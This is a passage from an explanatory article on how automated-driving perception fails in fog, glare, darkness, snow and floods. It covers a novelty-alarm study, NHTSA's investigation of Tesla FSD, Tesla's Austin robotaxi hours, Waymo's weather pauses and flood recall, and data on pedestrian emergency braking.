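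The alarm needs at least 13 runs to go off, because twelve correct guesses in a row bring the score to about 95 and the thirteenth takes it past 100. The average of 14.45 runs is close to that minimum. The simulation used a run every 50 seconds. With a run every five minutes, the earliest possible warning would come at about 6:05 p.m., and with one every ten minutes, at about 7:10 p.m., after the failures had started. A fleet that pools its images would therefore get a much earlier warning than a single aircraft.

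The delay before the alarm has no guaranteed limit, because a slight enough change can go unnoticed for a long time. On small photographs with artificial damage, the alarm needed about 24 images to detect fog or snow but 313 to detect stronger file compression. Luo and colleagues also tested the alarm on a real robot that repeatedly tried to dock with a target while they covered it with more and more white strips. The alarm went off at the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed at the 30th.

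Luo and colleagues intend the alarm to inform decisions about later runs, and they exclude sudden events within a run, so it would not help a car that drives into a fog bank.

### Novelty and error

For more than an hour of the simulated evening, the images were new but the steering still worked. How long this lasted depended partly on the alarm's comparison images, which extended to 5 p.m., although TaxiNet was trained only on morning images. With only morning images for comparison, the alarm would probably have gone off in the early afternoon, several hours before anything went wrong.

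The 1% guarantee limits alarms when nothing has changed. It doesn't mean that 99% of alarms occur in dangerous situations. Falling leaves could set off the alarm even if the detector found every pedestrian.

Detectors also fail in familiar conditions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenes are novel, and a detector fails in 20 of the novel scenes and 45 of the 900 familiar scenes. An alarm that flagged every novel scene and no others would catch only 20 of the 65 failures, and 80 of its 100 warnings would be for scenes the detector handled correctly.

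Luo and colleagues still have a good argument for monitoring novelty. Performance can stay level for a long time and then collapse, so a team that monitors only the success rate may learn of a problem too late to prevent harm. Novelty can also be measured without labels. When the novelty alarm goes off, a team could sensibly label a sample of the new images, measure the miss rate, and only then decide whether to restrict the system.

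### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

A warning to a driver has to work within seconds. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it detects other road users with cameras alone. Its software is supposed to recognize when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver.

In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened this stage, lists nine crashes and six more incidents to examine. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage.

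In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning software. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that the other six would have happened anyway.

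NHTSA suspects that the nine crashes are an undercount, because Tesla told the agency that limits in the company's data prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The number of miles driven in fog or glare is also unknown, so nobody can calculate a crash rate or say whether FSD with a supervising driver does worse in those conditions than a driver alone.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Another question was about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. In the letter, the agency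 still calls the defect "alleged". The investigation remained open in October, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

The letter also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and how this affected missed detections. A hypothetical example shows why a manufacturer might want a warning that goes off less often. Suppose the cameras are seriously impaired in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A warning that catches 95% of those minutes and goes off wrongly in 1% of the others would produce 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A stricter threshold might cut the false alerts to 100 but catch only 60 of the impaired minutes, leaving drivers without a warning in the other 40.

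The letter also quotes Tesla's advertising. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla wrote that it can drive in a whiteout. The agency asks whether such statements match what the system does in tests and on the road. A driver who believes them has less reason to take over in a whiteout.

### Night hours in Austin

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which opened in June 2025 with hours from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m., and on 3 October 2026 Musk announced an extension to 11 p.m. Potter quotes Musk as saying he did not extend the hours further because of the risk of running over pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

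The difficulty is physically plausible. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a kitten 15 cm tall is 5 pixels high at 30 m, and at night the noise in each pixel can exceed the contrast between its fur and the road. But Musk's remark is a company statement and includes no miss rate for pets or people. A pedestrian in a grey coat covers more pixels than a kitten but may have just as little contrast.

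A closing time also limits driving in the dark, but only loosely. The sun sets in Austin at about 7:15 p.m. in early October and 5:30 p.m. in early December. With an 11 p.m. closing time in both months, the cars would drive in the dark for nearly four hours a night in October and five and a half in December. The closing time mostly removes the hours when the streets are emptiest, and the cars still have to detect pedestrians in the dark.

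The federal investigation probably overlaps only slightly with this problem, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and gives darkness as an example of something headlamps may clear. Potter, however, writes that the two overlap directly.

### Waymo in snow and rain

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published more about its preparation for bad weather than about the results. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes driving in snowy places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula, deliberately losing grip on ice at closed test sites, and simulating rare events such as snow in New Orleans. The cars heat and clean their sensors, distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road, and slow down when they detect less grip. Waymo says it sets rules for when the cars may operate, based on local conditions.

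This covers all three parts of a safe limit, but it is the company's own description. The post gives a distance of "tens of thousands of miles" but no miss rates, crash rates or counts of human interventions in snow. If that meant 50,000 miles without a serious failure, it would rule out only failure rates above one in about 17,000 miles, at 95% confidence. An average American motorist drives 17,000 miles in roughly fifteen months.

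Waymo has only just begun carrying passengers in snowy cities. It opened its Denver service to selected riders on 1 September 2026 (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*) and started testing without drivers in Detroit only in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). It also plans to operate in Toronto, and experts cited by Hughes (2026, *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*) consider snow a solvable problem that will take more data and time.

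Rain has already caused trouble for self-driving cars, much of it because the software responded wrongly to hazards it had detected. In April 2026 floodwater swept away a Waymo car in San Antonio, according to Audacy (2026). In May the company recalled 3,791 vehicles. Their software could keep driving after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

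Quartz (2026) reported that on 20 May, a week after the recall, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in Atlanta during heavy rain and stood there for about an hour. Either kind of failure could have caused this. Cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of water, which reveals little about its depth, so a car can detect a flood and still misjudge whether it can get through. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and four Texas cities. It also said it was restricting access to areas prone to flash floods, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

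Waymo now usually pauses service in response to storms. It stopped in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash-flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas Due to Flash Flood Warnings*). On 23 November 2026 it paused across the Bay Area because of a forecast of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety (Lund, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving weather*). Waymo cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026). A stall could come from water on the sensors, a flooded street or software that stops too readily.

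Keeping the cars in the depot during bad weather is safe, and a forecast gives hours of notice, compared with seconds from a camera. But it makes the fleet's safety record harder to interpret, because if the cars stop for the worst 2% of hours, their crash rate covers only the other 98%. In icy conditions, a pause may be right however good the perception is. Before an ice storm in January 2026, officials in Atlanta asked all drivers to stay off the roads, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), which also noted that Waymo describes its cars as "all-weather drivers".

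### Emergency braking in the dark

Ordinary cars provide better statistics, because millions of them have automatic emergency braking that reacts to pedestrians. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without the system in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022). Cars with it had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% in the dark under street lighting, but on unlit roads at night she found no detectable difference.

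This result was measured on real roads, and it fits the camera tests in which darkness caused the largest losses. It doesn't isolate the effect of darkness, though, because unlit roads tend to be faster, and Cicchino also found no evidence of a benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. A car that detects a person at 25 m may stop in time at 40 km/h but not at 90 km/h. The cars in the study are also several years old now.

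In the institute's 2025 track tests, researchers drove three cars towards a dummy pedestrian at night. Two of the cars mostly failed to slow down when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' jackets, while the third stopped in nearly every run. Reflective strips make a person easier for a human driver to see, so how visible pedestrians are to people doesn't reliably predict whether a braking system will detect them.

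### Cameras alone or several sensors

Supporters of using cameras alone argue that they capture the most detail, cost little, and measure what human drivers also rely on. Using one type of sensor also avoids having to decide which to trust when two disagree. Musk has called lidar "a fool's errand". He also says cameras work very well in the dark if the network uses the photon count, which seems to mean the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve faint differences that processing would discard, but they cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel or where no light reached the sensor.

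Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that camera-only systems have "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", meaning that more data and training eventually stop making them safer. Price is now a weaker objection to extra sensors, since Potter reports that the carmaker Rivian puts lidar at a few hundred dollars per vehicle.

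The Tesla crashes give some support to using multiple types of sensor. In several, the cameras lost a vehicle ahead in glare, fog or dust, and detecting vehicles ahead is what car radar does best. It is unknown whether radar would have prevented those crashes. More sensors do not help when a car detects floodwater and drives on, as Waymo's cars did.

Comparing the two companies' crash rates would not settle whether radar and lidar help, because FSD has a human supervisor and runs almost anywhere, while Waymo's cars drive themselves in selected cities and do not run during storms. A fairer test would score one car's perception with and without its radar and lidar data, as the MUSES recordings allow. NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the data this test needs, namely the farthest distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.
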